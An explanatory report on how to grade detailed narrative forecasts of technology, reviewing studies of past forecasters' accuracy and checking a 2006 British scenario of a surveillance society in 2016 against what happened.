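# How accurate were detailed informal predictions of technology's spread?

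## What a narrative forecast is and how one can be graded

A narrative forecast is a prediction written as a connected account of a future period, with events, dates and actors, instead of as separate yes-or-no claims. It describes what will exist, who will use it and in what order things will happen. People have written such forecasts about most new technologies. Journalists have written histories of future decades, and AI researchers have described month by month how machines might overtake humans. People remember these stories and quote them years later as uncanny foresight or as a joke, depending on which paragraph they pick. Checking whether a forecast got the timing and order of events right, and whether it was more or less accurate than it seems, takes longer.

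In *What 2026 looks like*, for example, Kokotajlo (2021) set out to write "a detailed future history" of AI. He wrote an account of 2022, then an account of 2023 that assumed the first was correct, and continued this way to 2026. It was his best guess in the sense that he knew of no equally detailed story that seemed clearly more plausible to him. But he was never "confident that every single thing" in it would happen, as he told Clara Collier in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), an interview for *Asterisk* magazine.

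Forecasters also estimate the probability that a single event will happen by a given date, without describing how it would come about. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Kokotajlo now works, one of his co-authors gives a 60% chance that an "Automated Coder" will exist by January 2030 if development goes as fast as the technology allows. An Automated Coder is AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

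A trend extrapolation has no plot either. In the same update, Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain over unaided speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times unaided speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

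Planning scenarios are harder to tell apart from narrative forecasts. Planners write them to work out what an organisation would do if the world went a certain way. They often write several that contradict each other, and they disclaim prediction. The strategist Herman Kahn is sometimes called a "father of scenario analysis" (Muehlhauser 2017). He and Anthony Wiener gave their 1967 book *The Year 2000* the subtitle *A Framework for Speculation on the Next Thirty-three Years*, and later researchers graded its forecasts anyway. Some of the stories in later sections are also hard to classify. A poor grade means less when the author disclaimed prediction.

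### From a story to a list of claims

To grade a narrative forecast, the grader first lists its claims, meaning every statement that reality could contradict. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes companies in mid-2025 advertising AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer) as personal assistants that can order a burrito. Few people use them, but specialised coding agents begin to change programming, out of public view. That passage contains at least four claims: agents come out by mid-2025, companies sell them as assistants, the public mostly ignores them, and coding agents begin to change programming.

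Graders can divide the same narrative forecast into different predictions. People had found 14 predictions in a newspaper article by Isaac Asimov. When Spicer had a language model repeat the extraction for *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, it found 15. Only 10 matched, and the people and the model gave the same score to 7 of those. Spicer suspects that the model merged a space station and a return to the Moon into other claims about space. Merging affects the result because a merged claim is right only if all its parts are.

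The grader then has to decide what would count as the claim coming true, which many old forecasts make difficult. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, contrasts a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check, with a 1964 forecast of a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which the internet met that description depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions. Precise forecasts can also be hard to grade. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000, but the graders found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

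For scoring, the most useful scale comes from Arb, a research group. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, describes how he asked Arb to grade the predictions of three science-fiction writers, Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whose results belong to the next section. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the writers' nonfiction, and scored each prediction twice. The correctness score is 0 for a claim that is unambiguously wrong, 1 for an ambiguous one or a near miss, and 2 for one that is unambiguously right. The difficulty score is a judgement of how hard the claim was to foresee when the writer made it:

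| Difficulty | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | common knowledge at the time |
| 2 | most experts already expected it |
| 3 | a guess, but in line with existing trends |
| 4 | ahead of the trend, or surprisingly specific |
| 5 | real foresight, since no trend pointed that way |

A hit rate means very little without the difficulty score. A forecaster can be right often by sticking to safe claims, such as Muehlhauser's example that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. Some of Heinlein's hits came from predicting that nobody would travel in time. Karnofsky asks of Asimov whether getting half your predictions right is good, or no better than writing down things that might happen and flipping a coin on each. The answer depends on how unlikely the predicted events were. Ideally a grader would compare the forecaster with a simple method applied to the same claims, such as a poll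 of educated people at the time or a straight line through past data. Muehlhauser found that such comparisons are seldom possible for old forecasts, so graders have to rely on their own impression of difficulty.

Multiplying the two scores gives a number from 0 to 10, which Arb calls smartness. Oddly, a wrong claim gets 0 whether it was a wild guess or a near certainty, although getting a near certainty wrong is surely the worse mistake.

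### The four tests

This report grades every later case on the same four tests: arrival (whether the technology came to exist at all), timing (how early or late it came), order (whether events happened in the forecast sequence), and effects (who used it, which companies gained, what laws followed, and how daily life changed).

Arrival and effects should be kept apart because a forecaster can be right about an invention and wrong by decades about its diffusion, meaning its spread into ordinary use. The agents in *AI 2027* are a small example. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) counts the scenario as correct both that agents would arrive and that they would struggle to win users. The first verdict is based on OpenAI's release of ChatGPT agent in July 2025, while the second is a judgement, since the passage gives no number of users.

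### Why a good story is usually wrong

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each is 80% likely given that the steps before it have happened. The chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%.

Suppose a forecast tells a story in ten steps, each 80% likely whether or not the earlier ones happen. A forecaster with sound judgement can expect about eight of the steps to come true, even though the story is 89% likely to be wrong somewhere. A story is a conjunction of claims, so it can never be more probable than its least probable claim, and each added detail can only lower its probability. For a ten-step story to have even odds of being entirely right, each step would need to be about 93% likely.

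The proviso about earlier failures matters a good deal. If each step instead required all the previous ones, as when a law responds to a scandal that follows from a product, every step after the first miss would fail too, and the expected number of correct steps would drop from eight to about 3.6. Real stories lie somewhere between these extremes. If a graded forecast has six misses and they cluster after an early error, the forecaster may have made only one mistake.

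Graders work claim by claim because almost any long story fails as a whole. But a list of claims leaves out the order of events, which is much of what a story adds, so the order has to be measured separately.

### Measuring order, pace and confidence

The order score is the share of pairs of forecast events that happened in the forecast order. Suppose the forecast order is A, B, C, D and the events happen in the order A, C, B, D. Four events make six pairs: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. Only B and C happened in the wrong order, so the score is 5 out of 6, or 83%. Random ordering scores 50% on average, and a complete reversal scores 0%.

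A high score on a short list may be luck. Four events can be arranged in 24 ways, and four of those put at least five of the six pairs in the right order, so chance does that well one time in six. Some sequences also take no foresight to predict, because nobody can ban a product before it exists. And only events that have happened can be ordered, so a story can score 100% when only two of its ten predicted events have happened.

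For timing, the pace multiplier is the speed of real progress divided by the speed the forecast described. If a forecaster expected something in 10 years and it took 15, the multiplier is 10/15, or 0.67. A value of 1 means progress matched the forecast. The ratio is fairer than a count of years because being five years late is a larger error on a ten-year forecast than on a fifty-year one. If the thing forecast for year 10 still hasn't arrived after 15 years, the multiplier is below 0.67.

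The AI Futures Project uses the multiplier to correct its own expectations. It writes a detailed story, waits, and checks whether events are roughly on track. If they are, it estimates their speed relative to the story and adjusts the remaining dates. The check has to come first because "half as fast" makes no sense if events are following a different course. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* reports a low multiplier for the speed-up that AI gives to AI research, partly because the group now thinks the initial speed-up was smaller than the scenario assumed. That low multiplier therefore reflects both slow progress and an error in the starting estimate.

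A forecaster may even expect the event to come later than the date in their story. The modal year is the single most likely one, while the median year is the first by which the event is at least 50% likely to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The modal year is 2027 and the median is 2030. A story based on the modal year would put the arrival in 2027, though the forecaster would think it 80% likely to come later.

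Where a forecaster does state probabilities, the standard measure is the Brier score, after Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a paper on weather forecasts. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives it as

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fₜ − oₜ)²

where N is the number of forecasts, fₜ is the stated probability of event t, and oₜ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

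Stories seldom include probabilities, and Spicer considers the Brier score inappropriate for claims without them. Brier scores are also hard to compare across subjects. Muehlhauser points out that forecasters of sports or weather may score better than forecasters of rare disasters just because their questions are easier.

### How grading goes wrong

The most common fault in grading forecasts is a selection effect that arises before any scoring, when people remember forecasts, or choose them for grading, because they came true or failed spectacularly. Most arguments about long-range forecasting that Muehlhauser had seen were anecdotal. Writers listed prescient forecasts if they thought it feasible and failures if they thought it hopeless. Karnofsky tried to avoid the selection effect by picking his writers from a half-remembered phrase, "the Big Three of science fiction", and by leaving out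 their fiction, which had made them famous. The stories in the later sections are not a random sample either. People still talk about them, which is some reason to suspect that they are unusual.

Vague claims are easy to grade generously. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988, and a lenient grader can find a year in which that was true. Even when claims are clear, the score depends on how partial hits are counted. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, graded 69 of its own past forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its score is 48% if only full hits count, 57% with half credit for partial hits, and 59% if partial hits are left out, as near misses are in Karnofsky's tables.

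Graders also know how things turned out, which biases both of Arb's scores. A vague phrase seems to refer to the event that happened, and a correct claim seems to have been obvious. The risk is greater when forecasters grade themselves, as the AI Futures Project does. One precaution is to state in advance what evidence would change each verdict, as *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does in grading a well-known 2024 essay on AI. Arb offered critics five dollars for every spreadsheet cell they persuaded it to change.

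Some forecasts also include claims that are already true. *AI 2027* describes a leading company with a written document of goals and rules for its models, and the AI Futures Project concedes that this "was already true at the time we published". The claim would rate a difficulty of 1 on Arb's scale, but in a plain hit rate it counts as much as the boldest correct prediction in the story.

The later sections use published grades of the forecasts where they exist. The remaining grades are this reference's own and are labelled as such. Like all retrospective grades, they have the weakness that the grader already knew the outcome.

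## How often lists of technology predictions came true

Researchers who grade long lists of separate technology predictions usually find that between a third and a half came true. That range is a fairer benchmark than 100% for the stories in later sections. It is only a rough benchmark, though, because scores depend heavily on the grader, and a strict grader scored several well-known futurists at 10% or less.

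*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) covers the oldest predictions in these studies. It compares what Americans predicted about new technology and its effects with what happened. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on the way to coming true, although even the most recent were more than 30 years old. Predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change, so scepticism alone would not have given a forecaster a good record.

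Kahn and Wiener's 1967 book on the year 2000 lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by then. Richard Albright graded the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). As Muehlhauser describes in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), eight experts from industry and universities independently rated each innovation as "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" or "What?" (short for "What were they thinking?"). An innovation counted as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better, and about 45% passed. The judges gave their best marks to cheap worldwide communication, business computing, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. The judges differed a lot in how many innovations they thought had happened, and they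 agreed least on vague items such as new techniques for keeping fit.

Kahn and Wiener were far more confident than their 45% record justifies. They wrote that they would probably accept 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list. The remark is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser thinks they expected that share of the innovations to happen by 2000. His evidence is a second list in the same book, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener describe as even bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds from 1:5 to 5:1, or probabilities from about 17% to 83%, so they must have given everything on the main list a probability above 83%.

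The Brier score shows how costly this was. If they gave every innovation a 90% chance and 45% of them happened, their score would be

0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² ≈ 0.45,

when someone who always said 50% would have scored 0.25. Muehlhauser also considers a kinder reading, on which they meant only that each innovation had a chance of 65% to 90%. Even 65% on every item scores about 0.29.

Albright also sorted the innovations into nine fields. The judges rated about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication as correct, and 50% or fewer in every other field. Albright wonders whether Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, made computing easier to foresee. Wording may also have helped, since "pervasive business use of computers" is a much broader forecast than one that names a medical treatment. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye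 and colleagues, 2013) found a similar advantage for forecasts about computers and robots, and nothing else in its data explained it.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Arb's grading of the three science-fiction writers covers a similar period. Its researchers used pattern-matching and their own reading to find predictions in the writers' nonfiction, and paid contractors to help score them. Gavin Leech (2022) concluded in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". The counts below come from Karnofsky, who kept only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The last column adds near misses back in as failures.

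| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without near misses | Hit rate with near misses as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |
| All three | 171 | 218 | 69 | 44% | 37% |

Clarke made about 70% of these predictions, so the bottom row mostly reflects his record. The dates are weak evidence about timing because most of the predictions had no clear date, and Arb generally assigned those the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

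Asimov's best-known predictions, made in 1964, describe 2014. He was right that people would read documents and books on their phone screens, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars while a manned expedition was in the works. He was wrong that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky finds Asimov's correct predictions more impressive than Clarke's, many of which concern the details of rocketry or amount to saying that progress will be unexciting.

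Arb's difficulty scores don't show whether such hits were impressive. Leaving out near misses, Asimov and Clarke were right on 24 of the 45 claims that Arb rated 4 or 5 for difficulty (53%) and on 128 of the other 284 (45%). Hard predictions should fail more often than easy ones. The gap is small enough to be chance, but graders may also have rated some claims as harder partly because they had come true. Heinlein's results do follow the expected pattern, with one hit in 17 difficult claims.

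### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

Karnofsky calls the three writers' record "fine". He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. People often replied that nobody can foresee such things. Karnofsky answers that three novelists, guessing with little effort, got nearly half of their long-range predictions right, so more careful forecasts deserve attention. He accepts that past futurists were overconfident, but thinks they were able to make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true.

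Dan Luu, a software engineer, assessed a different group and was much harsher. Luu graded predictions by the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, where the predictions were old and definite enough. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, Ray Kurzweil 7% (his forecasts have their own section below), and the business author Patrick Dixon 10%. Most of the others' predictions were too vague or looked too far ahead to score.

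Some of the gap between 44% and these figures arises because Karnofsky leaves out near misses, while Luu counts them as misses. But the table shows that counting them as misses lowers the three writers' combined score by only about seven points, and Luu agrees that the three still did much better than the futurists on Wikipedia's list.

How graders divide the text into claims probably matters more. In his 1986 book *July 20, 2019*, Clarke wrote that the descendants of factory robots would work as undersea explorers, construction workers, crime fighters, nuclear plant inspectors, cybernetic companions and astronauts. Arb split the sentence into separate claims and marked the first four jobs right and the companions wrong. Luu marks a claim with parts joined by "and" as wrong unless every part is right. Under that rule, the sentence would count as one miss instead of four hits and a miss.

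The book also shows that lists of predictions and narrative forecasts can overlap. One claim Arb graded is that a character called Halley Archer began "antideath hormone therapy" in 2002, at age 92.

Luu and Arb also disagree about which sentences are predictions. Luu refuses to grade a statement that something "may" happen, since it is true whether or not the thing happens. Arb scored some of these as unambiguously right, including one that computers "may well" help people to be creative. It also counted a series of questions about how computers would affect professional sport as a correct prediction. Its graders gave Clarke full marks for saying that people should start worrying about the values of military robots, though they called the statement "almost too vague to mean anything". These are weaknesses in Arb's grading, and Luu is right that such scores are not comparable with scores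 for precise forecasts.

Arb was not always lenient. Clarke wrote in 1960 that surgeons would one day operate "a world away from their patients". Surgeons have done so, but Arb marked the claim wrong because the practice is "rare and dodgy". A single score can't show that Clarke was right that remote surgery would arrive but wrong about how widely it would spread. Leech recalls often smirking at a claim and then finding that it had come true under a different name, so the graders' first reaction to a 1950s prediction could be too harsh.

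Grading predictions strictly as right or wrong ignores how close they came, a problem *LessWrong* readers discussed in *dan luu on futurist predictions*. Suppose someone in 1960 predicted an unlikely event for 2010 and it happened in 2011, while someone else predicted one for 1965 that still hasn't happened. Both forecasts are wrong as written, but the first would have been far more useful. One commenter was annoyed that Luu criticises futurists for being too certain while refusing to grade those who hedge, but on reflection accepted that "may" is worse for a track record than either a flat prediction or a stated probability.

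Luu accuses Karnofsky of rounding up to suit the argument. In a small example of this, Karnofsky's summary describes Asimov as getting "about half" right and Heinlein as "closer to 35%", but his tables give 44% and 32%. Both summary figures are higher, though not by enough to matter.

Nobody seems to have graded the two groups under the same rules, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the people and how much from the grading. The people probably explain a good part of it. Luu's futurists tended to apply one or two big ideas, such as accelerating growth, to every subject, and they predicted many revolutionary changes within a decade or two. For the stories in later sections, a score around 40% under forgiving rules would be ordinary, and 10% under strict rules would not by itself show that a story was unusually bad.

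### Whether, when and with what effects

A single hit rate doesn't distinguish predicted technologies that never arrived from those that arrived late. Two related studies make this distinction. The consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, then called the Tauri Group, graded 300 technology forecasts for the US Defense Department, in a project that led to a paper by Fye and colleagues. They tested nine features of a forecast and found that only two were significantly related to accuracy: its method and how far ahead it looked. Forecasts based on expert opinion had the largest number of events that eventually happened. Forecasts from quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were best at predicting when events would happen.

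A plausible reason is that experts know what is technically possible, while extrapolating a trend produces dates. A narrative forecast is mostly one person's judgement about what will happen and when. If these findings carry over, it should be better at predicting whether a technology will arrive than when.

Bryce later repeated the exercise for Open Philanthropy with forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) draws 769 forecasts from 16 documents, including Kahn and Wiener's book, NASA plans and United Nations population projections. Analysts were able to check 435 of these and used 423 in the statistics. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted date. For example, an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. This range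 corresponds to a pace multiplier between about 0.77 and 1.43.

All the methods beat uninformed guessing by this test. Trend analysis beat expert opinion, and forecasts of the economy did worst. But the sample favours topics with good official statistics, because the analysts left out more than 300 forecasts that they could not verify with the information and time they had. The sample also covers population and farming, so the results are only partly about technology.

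The two studies seem to disagree about whether forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look. Fye and colleagues found that shorter forecasts were more accurate, while Mullins found no difference in accuracy between forecasts of ten years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years. Both findings can be true if forecasts lose most of their accuracy within the first ten years. Luu quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that the accuracy of experts' predictions about politics and economics fell towards chance about five years out.

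Both studies also found that events were as likely to come earlier than forecast as later. This is surprising, because famous futurists have a reputation for predicting things too early. But the comparison includes only events that have happened, so it leaves out the most overoptimistic forecasts, such as human hibernation by 2000.

Timing is hard to predict even one year ahead. The State of AI Report, published by the investor Nathan Benaich's firm, Air Street Capital, ends each edition with predictions for the next 12 months and grades them a year later. By its own count, 33 of the 69 forecasts graded so far were full hits. The report gives a reason for every verdict, so readers can dispute it, but the firm has an interest in grading its own forecasts favorably. Counting partial hits makes the biggest difference in the latest batch, where two of ten forecasts were full hits and five were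 partial, for a score of 20% if only full hits count and 45% if partial hits get half credit.

The authors attribute most of their misses to timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would explicitly become part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Other misses got the trend right but the company wrong, such as a forecast about Apple and on-device AI. In a July 2026 breakdown by topic, forecasts about the AI industry's products and behaviour scored 75% with half credit, while those about investment and geopolitics scored 38%, though each of these two groups had only four forecasts.

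Forecasts for one year and forecasts for 50 years both come out about half right, probably because forecasters choose what to predict. The report favors unlikely events, because predicting that nothing unusual will happen "would score well and say nothing". The economist Bryan Caplan, for example, has by his own count won all 23 of his public bets, which Luu attributes to taking the safe side against people with unrealistic opinions. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and he won, though Britain left one month into 2020. A hit rate near half may therefore reflect which predictions people think are worth writing down more than how far ahead they can see.

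Wise found that predictions of technology's effects on society were significantly less accurate than predictions of technical change. Arb's graders separated claims about what technology could do from claims about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Leaving out near misses again, the three writers were right on 110 of 216 claims of the first kind (51%) and 61 of 173 of the second (35%), and each writer did worse on the second kind.

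Luu gives an example of a forecaster who got a trend roughly right but not what people would do as a result. In 1998 Dixon correctly expected the cost of phone lines to keep falling, and concluded that homes would have many lines by 2005. But he also expected mobile phones and digital technology to spread much faster than they did, which would have made extra lines pointless.

### Whether experts did better

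Wise found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to the accuracy of predictions, and that expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it.

Sackman (1974) reached a similar conclusion in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique of the Delphi method published by RAND, the American research organisation where Kahn had worked. RAND researchers developed Delphi in the late 1940s to collect expert opinion. Panel members answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again, usually over several rounds. By the 1970s, companies and governments in many countries were using the method to forecast technology. Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies and found considerable evidence that laymen and experts often gave indistinguishable results.

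Sackman also doubted that agreement between the panellists meant much. Seeing the group's answer may push people towards it, which would make the result "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". The questions were often vague, and panellists made snap judgements on complicated issues. Sackman wanted institutions, companies and governments to stop using conventional Delphi until someone had validated it experimentally. But he judged Delphi by professional standards for questionnaires and experiments, not by how the forecasts turned out. He calls the claim that most Delphi results are unreliable "suggested, but not proven".

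If laymen and experts give the same answers, either the experts know little more about the future than laymen do, or the questionnaire fails to capture what they know. Wise's result favours the first explanation, because those predictions did not come from a Delphi panel. Fye and colleagues found that experts were good at predicting whether something would happen, which favours the second. Mullins found that trend analysis beat expert opinion, but this doesn't settle the question, because the people who extended the trends may also have been experts.

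Contrary to Wise, Luu argues that deep knowledge of a subject separates good predictors from bad ones. Luu's main evidence comes from people who were not professional futurists. Steve Yegge, a programmer who worked at Amazon and Google, made nine predictions in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years, and scored 4.5 under the same strict reading that gave the futurists 10% or less. In internal memos from the 1990s, Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives foresaw that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system, but Luu could not score the memos because they set no dates.

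Luu chose these people from memory because they had been right, and admits that this may bias the comparison. Luu does not think Yegge was merely lucky, because Yegge remained accurate after Luu first noticed him. Still, nobody has counted the knowledgeable insiders who made confident predictions in the same years and were wrong.

Luu and Wise may disagree partly because they mean different things by expertise. Wise asked whether technical knowledge helped people to predict over several decades. Luu's insiders were looking a few years ahead, often with information that outsiders lacked. When Luu joined Google in 2013, he found that what had looked like remarkable foresight from outside was based on trends that were fairly obvious from inside. Luu thinks Google's own data should have made the importance of mobile phones clear by 2010 at the latest, while some start-ups were still building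 for desktop computers in 2016.

This is relevant to the AI insiders in later sections, who also had information that the public did not. But such information is not enough to make predictions accurate. Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft after Gates and had equally good information, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

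## Britain in 2016 as surveillance researchers imagined it in 2006

In September 2006 the Surveillance Studies Network, a group of academics who study how organisations watch people, gave *A Report on the Surveillance Society* (Ball, Lyon and colleagues, 2006) to Britain's Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law. The report is mostly analysis, but one part follows a fictional London family through a week in 2006 and then through thirteen short scenes set in 2016. These scenes are easier to check than most old forecasts because they have a definite year and country, and footnotes that show the sources of many of the ideas.

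Gareth Jones manages call centres and his wife Yasmin is a social worker. They have three children, Ben, Sara and Toby, and Yasmin's mother Geeta lives nearby. The family is fictional, but the account of their week in 2006 stays close to fact, and its footnotes cite real systems like the ones used to monitor them. Airport staff search the Joneses because a profiling trial has flagged them for booking late, having travelled to Pakistan, including two people with Pakistani passports and asking for separate seats. After Ben joins a protest, a police officer considers requesting the travel-card records of everyone who got off at a nearby Underground station. A footnote reports that London's police made 7 such requests in 2004 and 243 in 2005.

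The systems of 2006 also make mistakes. Mud on Gareth's number plate makes a camera misread a 5 as a 6, so a stranger touring France may get a penalty notice.

### How the authors built the scenes of 2016

The researchers took incidents from that week and moved them forward ten years. They kept the characters at the same ages and in the same social position, so the scenes are a second snapshot rather than a continuation of the story.

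Many of the imagined devices came from technology already being tried out. The police drones were based on experiments in Los Angeles with small remote-controlled planes, and the full-body scanners on a test at Heathrow airport. The payment chips in shoppers' arms came from the Baja Beach Club, a nightclub in Barcelona that offered implants to its VIP guests. Other details came from government plans, technical standards and papers that nine experts wrote for the report. The Herald, a Scottish newspaper that retold the scenes, similarly described them as based on existing technology, stated intentions and other organisations' studies.

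Ball and colleagues wrote that they "did not want to get into the business of futurology or prediction", and offered the scenes as examples of changes that regulators would have to anticipate. They assumed that "things work as advertised", although they had argued earlier in the report that technology has limits and plans fail. They called the scenes "fairly conservative" because they left out wars and ecological disasters and kept the mixture of care and control that Britain had known since 1945.

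A further caveat appears only in the next part of the report, on regulation, which notes that the scenes do not show how regulation would affect surveillance. This turned out to be a large omission, because law and politics stopped or delayed several of the things the family encounters.

The Herald kept the phrase "fairly conservative" but left out the disclaimer and the assumption that everything works. It also called the authors "futurologists" and moved the scenes to 2017. Its readers could easily mistake the scenes about the Joneses, written as illustrations for regulators, for a forecast.

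The authors said they were not making predictions, so a bad grade reflects more on their method of projecting pilot schemes and plans ten years ahead than on what they privately expected.

### Identity cards, borders and roads

In the scenes, identity cards are "still supposedly voluntary", but Ben's friend Aaron, who refuses to have one, can't apply for government jobs, claim benefits, get a student loan, or board a plane or mainline train. This modestly extended government policy, because Parliament had passed a law for identity cards earlier in 2006.

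The government elected in 2010 announced that it would end the cards for British citizens and destroy the database behind them, according to an update that several of the same researchers wrote for the *Information Commissioner's report to Parliament on the state of surveillance* (Information Commissioner's Office, 2010). Non-citizens still had to have cards, which worried the researchers because it looked discriminatory.

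The scenes include no elections, but Britain was due at least one general election before 2016, and the two main opposition parties already opposed the cards. Anyone who gave even odds to a change of government should have given the cards roughly even odds of disappearing.

The plan came back in September 2025, when Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced a national digital ID to curb illegal migration. SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026) reports a projected cost of £1.8 billion over three years and a petition against the plan signed by nearly 3 million people. Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, dropped it in July 2026, before taking office. A spokesperson quoted in New Vision's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026) said employers would still have to check that new staff had the right to work.

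So Britons have no card, but they have to prove who they are more and more often. *UK lawmakers grapple with divide between working digital ID sector, future plans* (Burt, 2026) reports that certified identity checks by private companies are close to mandatory. The researchers had already written in 2010 that government departments went on identifying and verifying people without the card. But Aaron's predicament has not come about, and it would be generous to credit the scenes with a correct prediction.

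At the border the Joneses meet BorderGuard, a private consortium that runs immigration control for Britain, the United States, the European Union and other rich countries, and buys data on travellers' shopping. No consortium like this exists. Private contractors supply equipment, but Britain's Border Force is part of the Home Office, the interior ministry, and other governments also still run immigration control themselves.

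The prediction about border machines was more accurate. In the scene, cameras and scanners check travellers' faces, irises and fingerprints against a biometric passport. Britain began testing automatic gates in 2008, and by 2016 they were common at its large airports. The gates compare a traveller's face with the photograph on the passport's chip, but they don't check irises or fingerprints. A separate British iris-scanning scheme had closed by 2016. Since October 2025 the European Union has taken fingerprints and a facial image from British visitors at its borders.

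In the scenes, everyone also goes through a full-body scan at customs, which Ball and colleagues call "a virtual strip search". British airports were using such scanners by 2010, but at the security check before departure, where only some passengers go through them. Software later replaced the image of the body with a generic outline.

The prediction about roads was less accurate. In the 2016 scenario, number-plate cameras record Gareth's mileage and the system charges his bank account automatically. The government was seriously considering road charging in 2006, but ministers gave up the idea of a national scheme after about 1.8 million people signed a petition against it on the prime minister's website in 2007. The government revived mileage charging in the November 2025 Budget, but only for electric and plug-in hybrid cars. The charge is due to start in April 2028 and will use odometer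 readings instead of cameras.

### A new interception law, seven years late

After Ben is stopped at a protest, his internet provider receives an automated order to save all his traffic and pass it to the police. The order is made under "RIPA 2", an imagined successor to the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, which governed the interception of communications. In a footnote, Ball and colleagues assume that police and security services would want the 2000 Act's loopholes closed, and that a highly publicised scandal about terrorism or paedophilia would lead to a new law in 2009.

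Parliament did pass a new law, the Investigatory Powers Act, but in 2016 and after a scandal of the opposite kind. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for American intelligence, leaked documents that showed how much American and British agencies were already collecting. Brooke's *It's been 10 years since the Snowden leaks. Has anything changed?* describes the three British reviews that followed. A parliamentary committee did little to question what the spies were doing, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation suggested improvements, and a panel on which Brooke sat made recommendations. The resulting Act set out which kinds of state surveillance were allowed, including bulk interception, and who had to authorise them.

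The scene is right that Britain would get a new law by 2016 and that it would leave the state with broad powers, but wrong about the cause. An outcry over too much surveillance led to a law that put much of that surveillance on a firmer legal footing. The order Ben receives is also more automatic than the real system, in which reading someone's messages requires a warrant.

### Number plates, drones and faces

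In the scenes, number-plate cameras have covered the whole country since 2008. This is the most accurate of the thirteen claims graded here and one of the safest. The police chiefs' association had already published a national strategy for 2005 to 2008 that included a camera network, teams to intercept vehicles and a data centre able to store 50 million readings a day. Ball and colleagues probably took their date from it.

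By 2010 Britain had about 10,000 such cameras, and the data centre received 10 to 14 million readings a day, at most 28% of its planned capacity. Growth was very fast in some places, such as Devon and Cornwall, where police recorded 6.7 million readings in 2007 and 63.9 million in 2008. The cameras also gained new uses, as the scenes imply they would. From 2007 London's police could see readings from the congestion-charge cameras in real time, at first only for national security.

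The scenes go further, giving police and private guards access to "just about every database" through the Police National Computer. By 2010 number-plate readings were linked to that computer, to vehicle and insurance records and to counter-terrorism databases, which was still far from every database. In another scene the health service has a national patient database that is "working properly", but in 2010 the researchers described enormous difficulties with health service IT. Assuming that systems work as advertised made this prediction considerably less accurate.

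Police drones arrived later than the scenes predicted. In the scenes, London's police introduce drones for the 2012 Olympics, keep them because they are a success, and fly them over the protest that Ben and Aaron attend. In 2010 the researchers still thought drones would probably feature in the policing of the Games. Their evidence was a trial by Merseyside Police and a plan by several southern forces to use drones, possibly for tasks such as catching fly-tippers and tractor thieves.

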